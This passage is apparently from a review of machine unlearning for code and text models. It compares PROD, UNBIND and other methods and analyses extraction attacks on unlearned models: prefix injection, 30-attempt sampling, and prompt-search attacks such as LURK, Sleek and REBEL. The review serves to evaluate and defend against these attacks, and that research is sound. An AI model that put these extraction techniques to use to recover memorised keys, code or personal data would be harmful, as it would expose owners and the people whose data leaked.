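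In the remaining ablation, Jiang and colleagues found that cross-entropy worked better than the KL divergence or the related Jensen–Shannon divergence. The KL result is puzzling because the KL divergence from a fixed target to the model equals the cross-entropy minus the target's entropy, a constant, so the two losses have identical gradients. The gap must come from something else, perhaps a KL divergence taken in the other direction or a difference in implementation.

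### Usefulness after PROD

To compare methods, Jiang and colleagues count how often one is at least as good as a rival on both forget quality and utility and better on one of them. On CodeLlama-7B, PROD scored 41.8% for copyrighted files, 70.4% for insecure code and 58.0% for deprecated interfaces. The best of the four older losses scored 15.3%, 24.5% and 51.6%, so PROD's lead was small only on deprecated interfaces. Choosing each method's learning rate for forget quality alone probably helped PROD, because its loss has a floor and a high learning rate therefore does it less harm.

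Three volunteer developers also compared outputs on 60 samples without knowing which method had produced them. They preferred PROD's output in 76% to 92% of comparisons, depending on the method it was compared with, usually because it was still useful, while the other models often returned nothing or garbled output.

PROD preserves utility without any retain data, relying entirely on the assumption that the model's next most likely tokens are also sensible code. This assumption holds better at some positions than at others. If the forgotten token is a variable name, the runner-up is probably another reasonable name, but the opening bracket after `range` has no good alternative. For copyrighted files, PROD's loss covers every token, so it sets the bracket's target probability to zero too and trains the model towards the most likely of the remaining tokens, which together had only a fraction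 of a per cent of the probability. The tail cut removes the worst candidates at such a position but cannot supply a correct one.

An independent test found similar drawbacks. In *Towards Knowledge Alignment in Code LLMs*, Tran, Vu and colleagues (2026) applied PROD's loss to calls to deprecated functions in four code models. On StarCoder2-3B, PROD taught the model to avoid the deprecated call but, in most cases, not what to write instead. The share of outputs with the deprecated call fell from 57.4% to 11.7%, but the share with the correct replacement rose only from 7.2% to 18.6%, and the share with neither call rose from 35.4% to 69.7%.

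Utility fell on all four models. The table gives the percentage of HumanEval problems solved on the first attempt, with SimNPO for comparison.

| Model | Before unlearning | PROD | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 41.76 | 38.66 | 39.65 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 18.03 | 14.51 | 13.37 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 29.88 | 25.38 | 25.01 |
| CodeGen-2B | 24.88 | 19.99 | 20.73 |

PROD did better than SimNPO on two models and worse on the other two. It still offered the better trade-off because it removed deprecated calls more thoroughly, but its relative losses of 7% to 20% are hard to reconcile with the claim that it leaves general ability almost unchanged. The forget sets here were large, roughly 9,400 to 11,100 samples per model, which may explain part of this discrepancy.

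Tran and colleagues recovered some of the loss by adding a term that rewards the correct replacement over the deprecated call in the same context. With that term, StarCoder2-3B wrote the replacement in 51.6% of outputs and the deprecated call in 4.2%, and all four models solved more HumanEval problems than with PROD alone. Developers can use this term only when they know the correct replacement, as they would for a renamed function but not for a proprietary file.

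### PROD needs the forgotten code throughout training

PROD needs the forgotten code throughout unlearning. It first uses each snippet to record the original distribution and identify which token's probability to set to zero. Training then goes through every forgotten snippet in every epoch, because computing the model's current prediction at a position requires the true tokens before it. PROD would therefore still need the code during training even if the targets were stored in advance.

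Whoever runs PROD must therefore keep a readable copy of the code until training ends. To have a leaked key removed, its owner must give the developer the key or at least confirm which string it is. The claim that PROD withstands attacks without exposing the forgotten data applies to the unlearned model's outputs, not to its training.

### How UNBIND finds and changes the relevant states

PROD acts on every token of a snippet, although memorisation seems to be concentrated in relatively few of them. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (Zhang, Shang and Li, 2026) compares the probability a model gives each token with that given by a reference model that had seen less of the text. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the top 10% of positions accounted for between 30% and 89% of the model's total positive advantage over the reference. The paper uses this result to motivate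 gated subspace steering (GSS), which changes a model's activations only at selected positions. UNBIND applies a similar idea to code.

A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, passes its input through a stack of layers. At each position, every layer outputs a long vector of numbers, called a hidden state, and the final layers turn that vector into logits. UNBIND works on the hidden states of a single layer. Shan and colleagues scanned all the layers of two 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeLlama, on two code collections. In all four settings, they selected a layer close to the output, such as layer 23 of 28 (counting from zero) for Qwen2.5-Coder on one collection.

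The first component is a detector for hidden states linked to the forgotten code. Shan and colleagues collect states while the model reads forgotten and retained code, and compute the average of each group, $\mu_f$ and $\mu_r$, and the covariance matrices, $\Sigma_f$ and $\Sigma_r$, which describe how the states vary around those averages. The detector is a direction $w$, scaled to length one:

$$w \propto C^{-1}(\mu_f - \mu_r), \qquad C = \Sigma_f + \Sigma_r + \text{a small stabilising term}$$

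This is Fisher's discriminant, a classical way to separate two groups. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ reduces the influence of features that vary widely within the groups. Suppose hidden states have only two independent features. The group averages differ by 3 on the first, which has a combined variance of 9, and by 1 on the second, which has a combined variance of 0.25. Without the stabilising term, the detector's weights are in the ratio 3/9 to 1/0.25, or about 0.33 to 4. The second feature gets twelve times the weight, despite its smaller difference, because it separates individual states more reliably.

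UNBIND then measures how far a state $h$ scores above the average for retained code, and treats anything below that average as zero:

$$a(h) = \max(w^\top h - w^\top \mu_r,\; 0)$$

The second component is a direction $v$ along which to change the states that the detector finds. For every forgotten token, Shan and colleagues compute the gradient $g$ of that token's ordinary training loss with respect to the hidden state, which shows how small changes to the state would affect the loss. Shrinking the part of $h$ that lies along a unit direction $u$ by a small fraction $\eta$ changes the loss by approximately

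$$-\eta\,(u^\top h)(g^\top u)$$

UNBIND chooses the direction with the largest average increase over the forgotten tokens. If the rows of $H_f$ and $G_f$ hold the $n$ states and their gradients, that direction is the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue of

$$A_f = \frac{H_f^\top G_f + G_f^\top H_f}{2n}$$

Since $v$ and $-v$ solve this equally well, UNBIND uses separate forgotten examples to pick the sign for which subtracting $v$ should raise the loss. The calculation treats each state in isolation and assumes small changes. Shan and colleagues acknowledge it does not guarantee a higher loss over a full sequence, so the case for using $v$ depends on experiments.

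During generation, UNBIND replaces each hidden state $h_t$ at the chosen layer with

$$\tilde h_t = h_t - \kappa\, m(h_t)\, a(h_t)\, v$$

Here $\kappa$ sets the strength, and $m(h_t)$ is the gate, which is 1 if $a(h_t)$ reaches a threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. If $\tau$ is 0.5 and $\kappa$ is 20, a state with an activation of 0.3 stays unchanged, while one with an activation of 0.8 moves by 16 units. UNBIND applies the rule to the prompt and to newly generated tokens, and needs no gradients or second model at this stage.

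Shan and colleagues calibrate the threshold and strength on data they did not use to build the two directions. They try four thresholds and seven strengths, and reject any pair that, on retained code, raises the average loss by more than 0.01, shifts predictions from the original by a KL divergence of more than 0.01, or lowers BLEU by more than a similar allowance. From the remaining pairs, they choose the one that gives the forgotten code the highest loss. The chosen threshold lets through about three-quarters of the positive detector activations on forgotten code. The final comparison of strengths uses only ten forgotten examples, though the main tests cover all 300.

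### Why UNBIND uses two directions

Pushing states back along the detector direction $w$ would be simpler, but it could make them look like retained code to the detector without making the forgotten token any less likely. The direction $w$ only describes how states from forgotten and retained code differ, and the later layers may make little use of that difference when they predict the next token. Zhang, Shang and Li give the same reason for separating the two directions in GSS.

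The ablations support using $w$ and $v$ for separate jobs. Shan and colleagues found that the two were only weakly aligned across layers. When they used $w$ for both jobs, the model's output was closer to the forgotten code by BLEU in all four settings.

Replacing the Fisher detector with the plain difference between the group averages suppressed the forgotten code even more, but ruined the model. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose on retained code from 1.7–3.0 in the original models to 10–220. A detector that ignores variation within the groups probably fires on much ordinary code.

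Removing the gate was just as destructive. With $v$ applied at every position, the models solved none of the 378 problems in MBPP+, a set of Python exercises, in three settings. In the fourth they solved 37, compared with 163 for the original. UNBIND chooses $v$ from forgotten code alone, so only the detector and the calibrated gate protect other programs. With both in place, the number of MBPP+ problems solved stayed within six of the original model's in every setting.

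A gate does not guarantee this. In Shan and colleagues' tests, CodeLlama with GSS solved 162 MBPP+ problems on one code collection and none on the other. But they ran their own adaptation of GSS, so the failure may not be typical of the method. GSS builds its detector from tokens that the model predicts better than a reference does, while UNBIND compares forgotten with retained code directly, which may be the better signal when a developer knows exactly what to suppress.

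If a prompt produces a hidden state that falls below the gate's threshold, UNBIND does not intervene at that position. The prediction there depends on the original weights and any changes UNBIND made at earlier positions. UNBIND's resistance to extraction therefore depends on how well a detector fitted to a few hundred ordinary prompts recognises the same code in an unusual context.

### What each method leaves behind

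PROD alters the model's weights, so if a developer releases only the new weights, an adversary cannot switch PROD off and needs another way to recover the snippet.

PROD is still not a method of erasure, because its loss depends only on output probabilities and does not require the hidden states to lose their information about the snippet. It also trains only on contexts made of the snippet's true tokens, so once the unlearned model writes a different variable name, it is in a context that PROD never trained on. Some of the effect clearly carries over to such contexts, because all four models that Jiang and colleagues tested reached near-perfect forget quality while writing whole continuations by themselves. Experiments are needed to show how much of the effect survives under other prompts or further training.

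UNBIND leaves the model's weights unchanged and works only while its module, which consists of two vectors and a few numbers, is attached. The published procedure ends by removing the module. Anyone who has the weights can run them without it and get the original model, with every forgotten snippet as extractable as before. Publishing the weights together with the module would therefore still expose the memorised code.

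UNBIND is therefore suitable only for a model that the developer hosts and outsiders reach through prompts. Even then, the developer holds a model that can reproduce the code, which matters if someone steals the weights, another team deploys them without the module, or the law requires erasure. The stored detector adds a smaller risk, because someone who obtained it along with the weights could use it to score how closely a passage resembles the forget set.

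Because UNBIND leaves the weights unchanged, a developer can remove or recalibrate a module that turns out to harm the model. Reversing PROD requires a saved copy of the old weights, and that copy carries the same risk as the weights under UNBIND.

Neither method aims to match the retrained reference's behaviour. The reference would still write the bracket after `range`, but PROD's target assigns that bracket zero probability. UNBIND's calibration maximises the loss on forgotten code within the limits, with no threshold for sufficient suppression. For Qwen on one of the collections, the BLEU overlap with the forgotten code was 0.485 in the original model, 0.091 in the retrained reference and 0.004 with UNBIND. UNBIND's output was therefore much less like the forgotten code than the output of a model that had never seen it. Such a low score shows strong suppression, and an observer who knows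 what overlap is normal might notice the gap.

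## Extraction tests on unlearned code models

Two research groups have tested whether PROD resists extraction, and their results seem to conflict. Jiang and colleagues, who designed PROD, report that it resisted an attack that worked on all four older losses. Shan and colleagues compared PROD with UNBIND and extracted long exact spans from 63 to 212 of 300 forgotten snippets, depending on the model and the code collection. Much of the difference probably comes from how thoroughly each group trained PROD.

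### PROD's own test

Jiang and colleagues used the 100 files from The Stack in their copyright benchmark. They trained CodeLlama-7B on the files for ten epochs, mixed with about nine times as much other code, and then unlearned the files with PROD, gradient ascent, DPO, NPO and FLAT. They tested the unlearned models with prefix injection, in which the tester supplies the opening tokens of a forgotten snippet and checks whether the model continues it. They tried several prefix lengths and scored each output by its BLEU overlap with the forgotten code.

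PROD scored about 0.05, and every other method scored above 0.3. In the conference paper, Jiang and colleagues put PROD's score below 0.05 and introduce the measure differently, as the drop in forget quality. The two measures can differ. For example, if an attack lowers forget quality from 0.95 to 0.90, the drop is 0.05 but the overlap with the forgotten code is 0.10. Jiang and colleagues describe the conference paper's results as similarity to the forgotten code, so the preprint's definition is probably right.

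They tested only checkpoints that kept at least 60% of the original model's HumanEval performance. This filter is necessary because a broken model can pass an extraction test. In Shan and colleagues' tests, for example, the CodeLlama model that GSS had ruined had an overlap of only 0.000014 with the forgotten code.

The filter also affects the comparison, because the older methods' checkpoints that had forgotten the most had lost too much utility to qualify. The eligible ones had forgotten less and might have scored above 0.3 without any attack. The test is therefore good evidence that the older methods could not make a model forget these files and keep it useful, but much weaker evidence that a prefix can bring back code a model had stopped producing. Showing that would require each checkpoint's score with and without the attack.

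For PROD, prefix injection adds little to the ordinary forgetting test, which already gives the model the first half of each file. PROD also trains on whole files with an empty prompt, so it has already lowered the probability of the next token after every true prefix of a file. A harder test would use contexts that PROD had not trained on, such as a prefix with renamed variables.

The model also had only one chance per prompt, because Jiang and colleagues used greedy decoding. And an average can hide a few bad failures. If a model reproduced five of the 100 files in full and had no overlap with the other 95, its average would be exactly 0.05. (This is an extreme case, since unrelated code usually overlaps a little.)

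### Thirty attempts per snippet

Shan and colleagues made many more extraction attempts. They planted 300 Python snippets from CodeSearchNet, a public collection of functions, in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and CodeLlama-7B, and did the same with 300 snippets from The Stack. After unlearning, they prompted for each snippet under six conditions: the ordinary prompt, that prompt followed by the first 16, 32 or 64 tokens of the withheld code, the prompt reworded as an instruction, and the prompt formatted as a code block. Under each condition they generated one greedy and four sampled completions of up to 256 tokens, for a maximum of 30 completions per snippet.

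The table shows how many of the 300 snippets had at least one completion that exactly reproduced 50 or more consecutive tokens, followed by how many had one that reproduced 100 or more. Tokens already in the prompt do not count. SimNPO here includes a term that keeps predictions on retained code close to the original model's. The task-vector method trains the original model further on the forget set, then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original weights.

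| Model tested | Qwen, CodeSearchNet | Qwen, The Stack | CodeLlama, CodeSearchNet | CodeLlama, The Stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 201 / 65 | 188 / 93 | 253 / 149 | 262 / 161 |
| Retrained reference | 11 / 1 | 50 / 15 | 11 / 2 | 63 / 18 |
| PROD | 63 / 13 | 144 / 67 | 147 / 34 | 212 / 100 |
| Task vector | 62 / 13 | 112 / 47 | 113 / 26 | 173 / 69 |
| GSS | 61 / 14 | 13 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 159 / 67 |
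| FLAT | 9 / 3 | 59 / 23 | 147 / 46 | 0 / 0 |
| SimNPO | 7 / 2 | 77 / 27 | 25 / 7 | 103 / 31 |
| UNBIND | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 0 |

UNBIND is the only method that did well in all four settings. PROD leaked more than the retrained reference in every setting, and on The Stack it still leaked most of what the original model did.

These counts leave out snippets shorter than 50 tokens. Shan and colleagues therefore also report mean best recovery, which is the longest exact span as a share of the withheld code, taken from the best attempt on each snippet and averaged across snippets. For Qwen on CodeSearchNet, it was 80% for the original model, 60% for PROD, 22% for the retrained reference and 6% for UNBIND. PROD reduced the number of snippets with long spans by more than two-thirds but mean best recovery by only a quarter, so the model probably still reproduced large parts of many shorter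 snippets.

Neither measure suits secrets. A 20-token key is too short to contain a 50-token span, and full recovery of one key among 300 snippets would raise the average by only a third of a percentage point. Exact matching can also miss copying that a lawyer would care about, such as a copy of a whole file with one token changed in every 40, which would contain no matching 50-token span.

### Why the number of attempts matters

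If an adversary has a 2% chance of recovering a snippet on each independent attempt, the chance of recovering it at least once in 30 attempts is $1 - 0.98^{30}$, or about 45%. If all 300 snippets had this 2% chance, a test with one sampled completion per snippet would recover about 6 of them, and a test with 30 per snippet would recover about 136. An unlearning method could therefore look nearly perfect in a single-attempt test and poor in a repeated one on the same model. In Shan and colleagues' test, the attempts are not fully independent, since six of the 30 are greedy and the rest share the same six prompts.

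Thirty attempts are still few for an adversary who can automate queries. If a snippet never appears in 30 independent attempts, a tester can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below roughly 10% per attempt. Pooling the snippets gives a tighter limit on the average rate. For Qwen on CodeSearchNet, UNBIND produced no 50-token span in up to 9,000 completions, which puts the average rate below about 0.03% under the same assumption. But if a particular snippet's rate were at that limit, an adversary with 10,000 attempts would recover a long span about 96% of the time. UNBIND's true rate may be far lower, or zero, but this test is too small to establish that.

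### A low BLEU score can miss extractable code

Tests that use only the ordinary prompt can miss forgotten code that a model can still produce, as the result for FLAT on CodeLlama and CodeSearchNet shows. With that prompt and greedy decoding, FLAT's BLEU overlap with the forgotten code was 0.030, about a third of the retrained reference's 0.089, which a developer could easily mistake for proof of success. Over the repeated attempts, the same model produced exact spans of at least 50 tokens from 147 of the 300 snippets, compared with 11 for the reference.

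BLEU also ranked two of the methods in the wrong order. SimNPO's BLEU score in this setting was 0.133, more than four times FLAT's, but it leaked long spans from only 25 snippets. For Qwen on the same collection, GSS and the reference had nearly equal BLEU scores (0.092 and 0.091), but GSS leaked long spans from 61 snippets and the reference from 11.

FLAT's template probably explains much of its failure. Shan and colleagues used a short comment stating that the code had been removed, and a prompt that already includes the snippet's first 16 tokens is past the point where that comment would begin. The published counts combine all six conditions, so sampling may also have contributed. The model still leaked code even though it had lost more than half of its score on HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval, solving 16 problems compared with the original's 38.

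Jiang and colleagues' prefix test would probably detect a failure that depends on prefixes, but it would miss one that appears only under sampling. Their published results for PROD therefore do not rule out a failure of the second kind.

### What the retrained reference reproduces

The reference model, retrained without the planted snippets, still produced spans of at least 50 tokens from 11 snippets in CodeSearchNet and 50 or 63 in The Stack. Some of these spans are predictable text such as licence headers, which are more common in The Stack's whole files than in CodeSearchNet's single functions.

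The rest may come from pretraining, since both collections are public. Before the experiment, Qwen's overlap with the CodeSearchNet snippets was already 0.085, close to the reference's 0.091. Shan and colleagues rightly note that such a score doesn't prove earlier memorisation. However, common syntax alone is unlikely to explain the exact 100-token spans that the CodeLlama reference produced from 18 snippets in The Stack. Running the extraction test on the released models would help separate these causes, but the published results cover only the adapted models.

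The leak counts should be read relative to the reference. On The Stack, Qwen's original model leaked long spans from 138 more snippets than the reference did, and PROD reduced this excess by 44 snippets, or 32%. On CodeSearchNet, PROD reduced Qwen's excess by 73%. For CodeLlama, the reductions were 25% on The Stack and 44% on CodeSearchNet.

By this standard, SimNPO was already sufficient for Qwen on CodeSearchNet. It leaked long spans from 7 snippets, fewer than the reference, and solved 79 HumanEval+ problems, compared with 78 for the original. UNBIND leaked even less, but leaking less than the reference is not evidence that more of the planted memory is gone.

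Shan and colleagues' combined score for forgetting and utility increases with this extra suppression, because full marks for forgetting require the overlap to be zero. On Qwen and The Stack, the retrained reference therefore scores 60 out of 100 and UNBIND scores 99. Since the retrained reference is the ideal outcome, the score is a poor guide to which method comes closest to retraining.

### Prompts designed to defeat UNBIND

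Shan and colleagues fixed all six prompt conditions in advance and applied them to every method. They do not describe an attack adapted to UNBIND, whose protection depends on its detector recognising the forgotten code.

The tested prompts probably favour the detector. Shan and colleagues fitted its direction on 240 of the 300 snippets and used the other 60 for calibration, then ran the extraction test on all 300. A prompt that supplies 64 true tokens of a snippet produces hidden states much like those used to fit the detector. The reworded instruction and the code block change only the text around those tokens.

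An adapted evaluation would search for contexts in which the detector stays below its threshold and the model still continues the snippet. It might find none, since the detector reads a layer close to the output, where the upcoming token already shapes the hidden state. Until someone runs that search, the near-zero counts are evidence only about six familiar kinds of prompt. For an adversary who has the weights and can switch UNBIND off, the relevant counts are those of the original model, which produced long spans from 188 to 262 snippets.

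### How far the two results for PROD conflict

The two tests of PROD differ in nearly every respect.

| | Jiang and colleagues | Shan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 100 whole files from The Stack | 300 Python snippets from each of two collections |
| Planting | Ten epochs, about one part forgotten code to nine parts other code | Eight to ten epochs of low-rank adaptation, with the same ratio |
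| PROD training | Ten epochs, learning rate chosen from five values | 10 or 13 updates at one learning rate |
| PROD settings | α = 0, top-p 0.8 | α = 0.2, top-p 0.9 |
| Attempts | One greedy completion per prompt | Up to 30 completions per snippet |
| Measure | Average BLEU | Snippets with long exact spans |
| Runs | Average of five random seeds | One seed |

PROD's score under the ordinary prompt largely explains the conflict. In Shan and colleagues' experiment on The Stack, PROD lowered Qwen's overlap with the forgotten code only from 0.153 to 0.137, and CodeLlama's from 0.143 to 0.124, whereas Jiang and colleagues report near-perfect forget quality for PROD on versions of both models. PROD had therefore barely suppressed the code in Shan and colleagues' experiment before the extraction attempts began. The long spans extracted afterwards are evidence of a weak unlearning run and do not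 show that repeated prompting defeats a strong one.

PROD's results in the re-test also varied with the forget set. On CodeSearchNet, it cut Qwen's overlap by 52% for Python, 76% for Java and 69% for JavaScript, and CodeLlama's by 33%, 18% and 28% respectively. With so much variation under one configuration, tuning could easily change the outcome.

Shan and colleagues had an obvious interest in UNBIND coming out ahead and little reason to look for settings that favored a rival. Their procedure for UNBIND allows 28 combinations of threshold and strength at each of Qwen's 28 layers, or 784 candidates. They varied PROD's strength in a separate comparison of forgetting and utility, but ran the extraction test on only one PROD configuration for each collection. The same concern applies to Jiang and colleagues, who chose learning rates for the four older losses by forget quality alone before applying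 a utility filter.

CodeEraser got a similar trial in Shan and colleagues' main comparison. It cut the overlap with the forgotten code by 20% for Qwen on CodeSearchNet and by between 2% and 5% in the other three settings:

| Setting | Original BLEU | CodeEraser BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, CodeSearchNet | 0.485 | 0.387 |
| Qwen, The Stack | 0.153 | 0.149 |
| CodeLlama, CodeSearchNet | 0.460 | 0.435 |
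| CodeLlama, The Stack | 0.143 | 0.140 |

CodeEraser is meant for short secrets such as keys, but here it had to treat the entire withheld continuation as sensitive, and it made a single pass over the 300 snippets. The result shows that this configuration does not suppress whole snippets, but it provides little evidence about whether CodeEraser suppresses keys. The extraction test did not include CodeEraser.

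Both findings about PROD can be true, because a thoroughly trained model probably resists the true prefixes that Jiang and colleagues tried, while a lightly trained one still leaks a lot. Neither test covers a thoroughly trained PROD model under repeated sampling. It would take fairly little compute to train PROD for ten epochs at its recommended settings on Shan and colleagues' snippets, run the same 30 attempts, and compare the counts with the retrained reference.

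### Planted memories and pretraining memories

Both groups planted the snippets shortly before trying to remove them. This allows a clean comparison, because the researchers know what the model learned and can train a reference model without it. It may also make the task easier than the one a real developer faces, or at least different from it.

Shan and colleagues planted their snippets in low-rank adapters. PROD and most of the other training-based methods then adjusted those same adapters, so they acted directly on the part of the model that held the planted snippets. Code memorised in pretraining is spread through the full set of weights and shares parameters with everything else the model learned, so a developer who wants to remove it has no separate adapter to adjust.

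Duplication is another difference. A widely copied file appears in pretraining after many different pieces of code, so many contexts may prompt the model to reproduce it. An unlearning run that covers one version of the file in one context may leave other versions and contexts unaffected. But code memorized in pretraining is not always robust. In Salerno and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning on unrelated Java files more than halved exact completion. It is hard to predict from planted snippets which effect would matter more.

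Planting also changed the models' general ability. The released Qwen model solved 121 of 164 HumanEval+ problems. It solved 78 after Shan and colleagues adapted it on the CodeSearchNet data, and 91 after they adapted it on The Stack. They measured utility loss from these lower starting points. UNBIND's loss of at most two problems is therefore a fair measure of the utility loss caused by the intervention itself, but the stronger released model might lose more.

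Some experiments use material that models memorised during pretraining. Chu and colleagues used secrets their models had already memorised, but scored only the most likely outputs. Jiang and colleagues did not plant the deprecated interfaces they tested, which most code models have seen many times. Neither group checked whether repeated extraction attempts recover a particular file from pretraining.

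### Personal data and indirect leaks

In *Mitigating Sensitive Information Leakage in LLMs4Code through Machine Unlearning*, Gu, Qu and colleagues (2025) created résumés for 500 fictional people and wrote ten questions about each, covering personal details such as passwords, addresses and bank accounts. They used GPT-4 to turn the questions into code-completion prompts, with 4,500 for unlearning and 500 for testing. Five experts checked whether each output contained any sensitive detail.

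The tests covered three unlearning methods on eight models from the AIXCoder, CodeLlama and CodeQwen families. The methods were gradient ascent alone (GA), gradient ascent with ordinary training on retained code (GA+GD), and gradient ascent with a KL term (GA+KL) that keeps predictions on retained code close to those of a model fine-tuned on that code. After unlearning, direct leaks, in which the model reveals the detail the prompt asks for, fell by more than half on average. The models kept at least 91% of their coding performance.

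Gu and colleagues also report a shift towards indirect leaks, in which the model reveals some other detail about the same person. They warn that unlearning may amplify this kind of leakage, but their figures show only that its share of the remaining leaks grew. Multiplying the overall leak rates by the share of each kind of leak gives the percentage of test prompts that produce it, shown here for GA+GD.

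| Model | Direct leaks before | Direct leaks after | Indirect leaks before | Indirect leaks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXCoder-7B | 11.4 | 5.5 | 11.8 | 7.6 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 16.0 | 2.0 | 12.6 | 3.6 |
| CodeQwen-7B | 11.2 | 1.9 | 12.1 | 3.2 |

Indirect leaks also fell, but by less, in every combination of model and method tested. A test that checks only for the requested password would miss an output that reveals the person's email address instead, and leaks of this indirect kind make up most of those that remain after unlearning.

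The study may not have measured memorisation. Gu and colleagues do not describe training the models on the résumés before unlearning, so the original models should have contained no information about these fictional people. Some prompts supply other details about the person, and a model can often produce a plausible email address from a name. Many of the recorded leaks may therefore have been copied from the prompt or guessed.

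The improvement on the 500 test prompts also suggests that the models learned a general habit of not filling in personal fields. Those prompts were not part of the unlearning data, although nearly all the people in them were. In about 17% of the outputs that withheld the data, the model wrote a variable name or abbreviation in place of the value, and in another 10.5% it left the field blank. This habit is useful against ordinary prompts, but it is a form of suppression, and Gu and colleagues did not test whether an adversary could get around it.

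### Probing for outdated interfaces

All the tests so far judge a model by its output. *Suppression is not Deletion*, listed for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, introduces CodeUnlearn-Bench, which also tests the model's internals. Its six kinds of test range from direct prompting to probes of every layer. They target knowledge of library interfaces that the model learned in pretraining, so testers don't need to plant anything in the model first.

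The paper applies the suite to four unlearning methods on compressed code models of about 7 billion parameters. The methods are supervised fine-tuning, gradient ascent with a retain term, ReLearn (which trains on substitute answers), and a weighted version of the task-vector method. At every checkpoint, a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations) could still tell deprecated interfaces from current ones about as well as on the original model.

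A probe result like this needs a comparison with a model that never learned the library. Deprecated and current calls often have different names or arguments, so a probe may be able to separate them from the input text alone. If the probe did equally well on that model, its accuracy would show that the unlearned model still encodes the text of the calls, but would not be evidence that it retains knowledge of the interface.

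The behavioural result is stronger. A small recovery fine-tune, a short further training of the unlearned model, brought the deprecated calls back in two model families and for two libraries. The calls were therefore still easy to restore even when direct prompts no longer produced them, and a developer who reported only the direct-prompt results would have overstated how much the model had forgotten. How much of a rebound is recovery rather than new learning depends on what the fine-tuning data contains and how quickly a model without the knowledge would learn it.

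CodeUnlearn-Bench tests interface patterns rather than verbatim snippets, and this distinction matters a lot for secrets. A deprecated call is a short pattern that occurs in thousands of files, and a probe that separates old calls from new ones extracts at most one bit per example. A random key of 40 hexadecimal characters contains 160 bits. An unlearned model could therefore still distinguish older interfaces from newer ones after losing most of the characters of a key.

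The four methods also do not include PROD or UNBIND. For any given input, every layer before the one UNBIND changes computes exactly what it did in the original model, so a probe on those layers would find the same information. PROD changes the weights and could remove some of that information, but only an experiment can establish whether it does.

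## Evidence from unlearned text models

Researchers have tested recovery more widely on models of ordinary text than on code models. The forgotten material is usually facts from novels, personal details or the biographies of invented people. Researchers have recovered some of it by rewording questions, sampling many answers and training the unlearned model a little further. But several studies overstate how much was recovered, mainly because they don't check how often a model retrained without the material would give the same answers by guessing.

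### Changed prompts

An unlearned model may refuse a question about a forgotten fact but answer the same question worded differently. *Harry Potter is Still Here!* (To and Le, 2025) presents LURK, a program that searches for text to add to the end of a prompt to make the model output what it retains about Harry Potter. To and Le found that even models considered successfully unlearned could leak details specific to the books.

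In *Step-by-Step Reasoning Attack*, Sinha, Baser and colleagues (2025) present Sleek, an attack that breaks a question about forgotten material into easier ones. A second model that still knows the Harry Potter books answers the original question step by step, and each step becomes a new question. People remove the unsuitable questions, and the unlearned model is asked the rest. For example, to find out whether a model still knew the name of Harry's school, the researchers asked where he made friends and where his dormitory was.

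The tests covered versions of Llama and Mistral, two families of open models, after unlearning with four methods. According to the paper's abstract, 62.5% of the prompts retrieved forgotten Harry Potter facts from a Llama model unlearned with WHP ("Who's Harry Potter"). The results table gives 34% for that model overall and 27.5% for questions about the fact itself. The tables list 62.5% as the rate on direct questions for a different method, Opt-Out, so the abstract probably names the wrong method. Opt-Out's overall rate on the same model was 43%. With UnStar, the most resistant method, Mistral leaked forgotten facts on 13% of prompts.

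Even the corrected figures are rough, because Sleek mostly counts a success when the reply contains certain keywords. This can catch a real leak inside a refusal. The Opt-Out model declined to name the school where Harry joined Gryffindor, but mentioned "his Hogwarts house". The method can also count a name that the model only repeats from the question. When asked who had studied at Hogwarts for seven years, the WHP model replied that it knew of no person called Hogwarts. For RMU, a method that pushes the model's hidden states for forgotten text towards a random direction, the reported failure rate of 100% includes gibberish replies.

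*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found a similar weakness using multi-hop questions, which require a model to combine several facts. Forgotten facts were often easy to recover, sometimes more easily with multi-hop questions than with simple ones. Language models wrote the questions and judged the answers, and the paper notes that their judgements may differ from people's.

*REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for a better prompt. One language model writes many variations of a question, the unlearned model answers them, and a judge model scores how much of the hidden answer each reply reveals. The best variations become the starting point for the next round. Over five rounds, REBEL tries up to 4,220 prompts per question.

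This test used a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters that had learned TOFU's biographies of fictional authors and then unlearned 10% of them. The table gives the percentage of the 400 forgotten questions for which at least one reply revealed the answer. GradDiff is gradient ascent with a retain term, the two IDK methods train the model to say "I don't know", and AltPO trains it to give a different but plausible answer.

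| Method | Original question | 1,000 samples, no search | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.00 | 1.75 | 8.25 |
| RMU | 0.25 | 1.75 | 16.50 |
| IDK, preference loss | 0.00 | 4.75 | 22.00 |
| IDK, ordinary loss | 0.50 | 3.25 | 22.00 |
| AltPO | 1.50 | 13.25 | 30.00 |
| NPO | 4.75 | 18.75 | 36.25 |
| SimNPO | 2.00 | 45.25 | 60.00 |

Every unlearning method looks nearly perfect when tested on the original question, but the ranking changes when an attacker searches for prompts that recover the forgotten information. REBEL's lead over plain sampling comes partly from being allowed more attempts. In a smaller experiment on SimNPO, most of the successful prompts came from the early rounds, so trying many different prompts seems to matter more than refining the good ones.

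The IDK model with the ordinary loss almost never wrote the true answer when asked. But when Rybak and colleagues fed it the true answer token by token, it still gave that answer an average probability of 0.55. Training had changed how the model began its reply much more than what it would write after the true opening, which is why such a model can be vulnerable. FLAT's template probably failed on code in the same way.

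REBEL's percentages are less reliable than they look because the model that writes the prompts can see the hidden answer, so a prompt may contain a hint. An outside adversary would not have the answer and would not know which of several thousand replies was correct. REBEL is therefore better as a stress test for a developer than as a simulation of a real attack.

The judge is another source of error. An expert reviewed a set of its verdicts and found no false positives among the highest scores, but Rybak and colleagues give no error rate for this check. They expect the judge's mistakes mostly to lower the success rates, because it may miss subtle leaks. But if it wrongly accepted only one reply in 10,000, a full search of 4,220 prompts would report a false leak for about a third of the questions. The results also don't include a model retrained without the biographies, which would presumably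 guess some answers correctly over so many attempts.

### Repeated sampling

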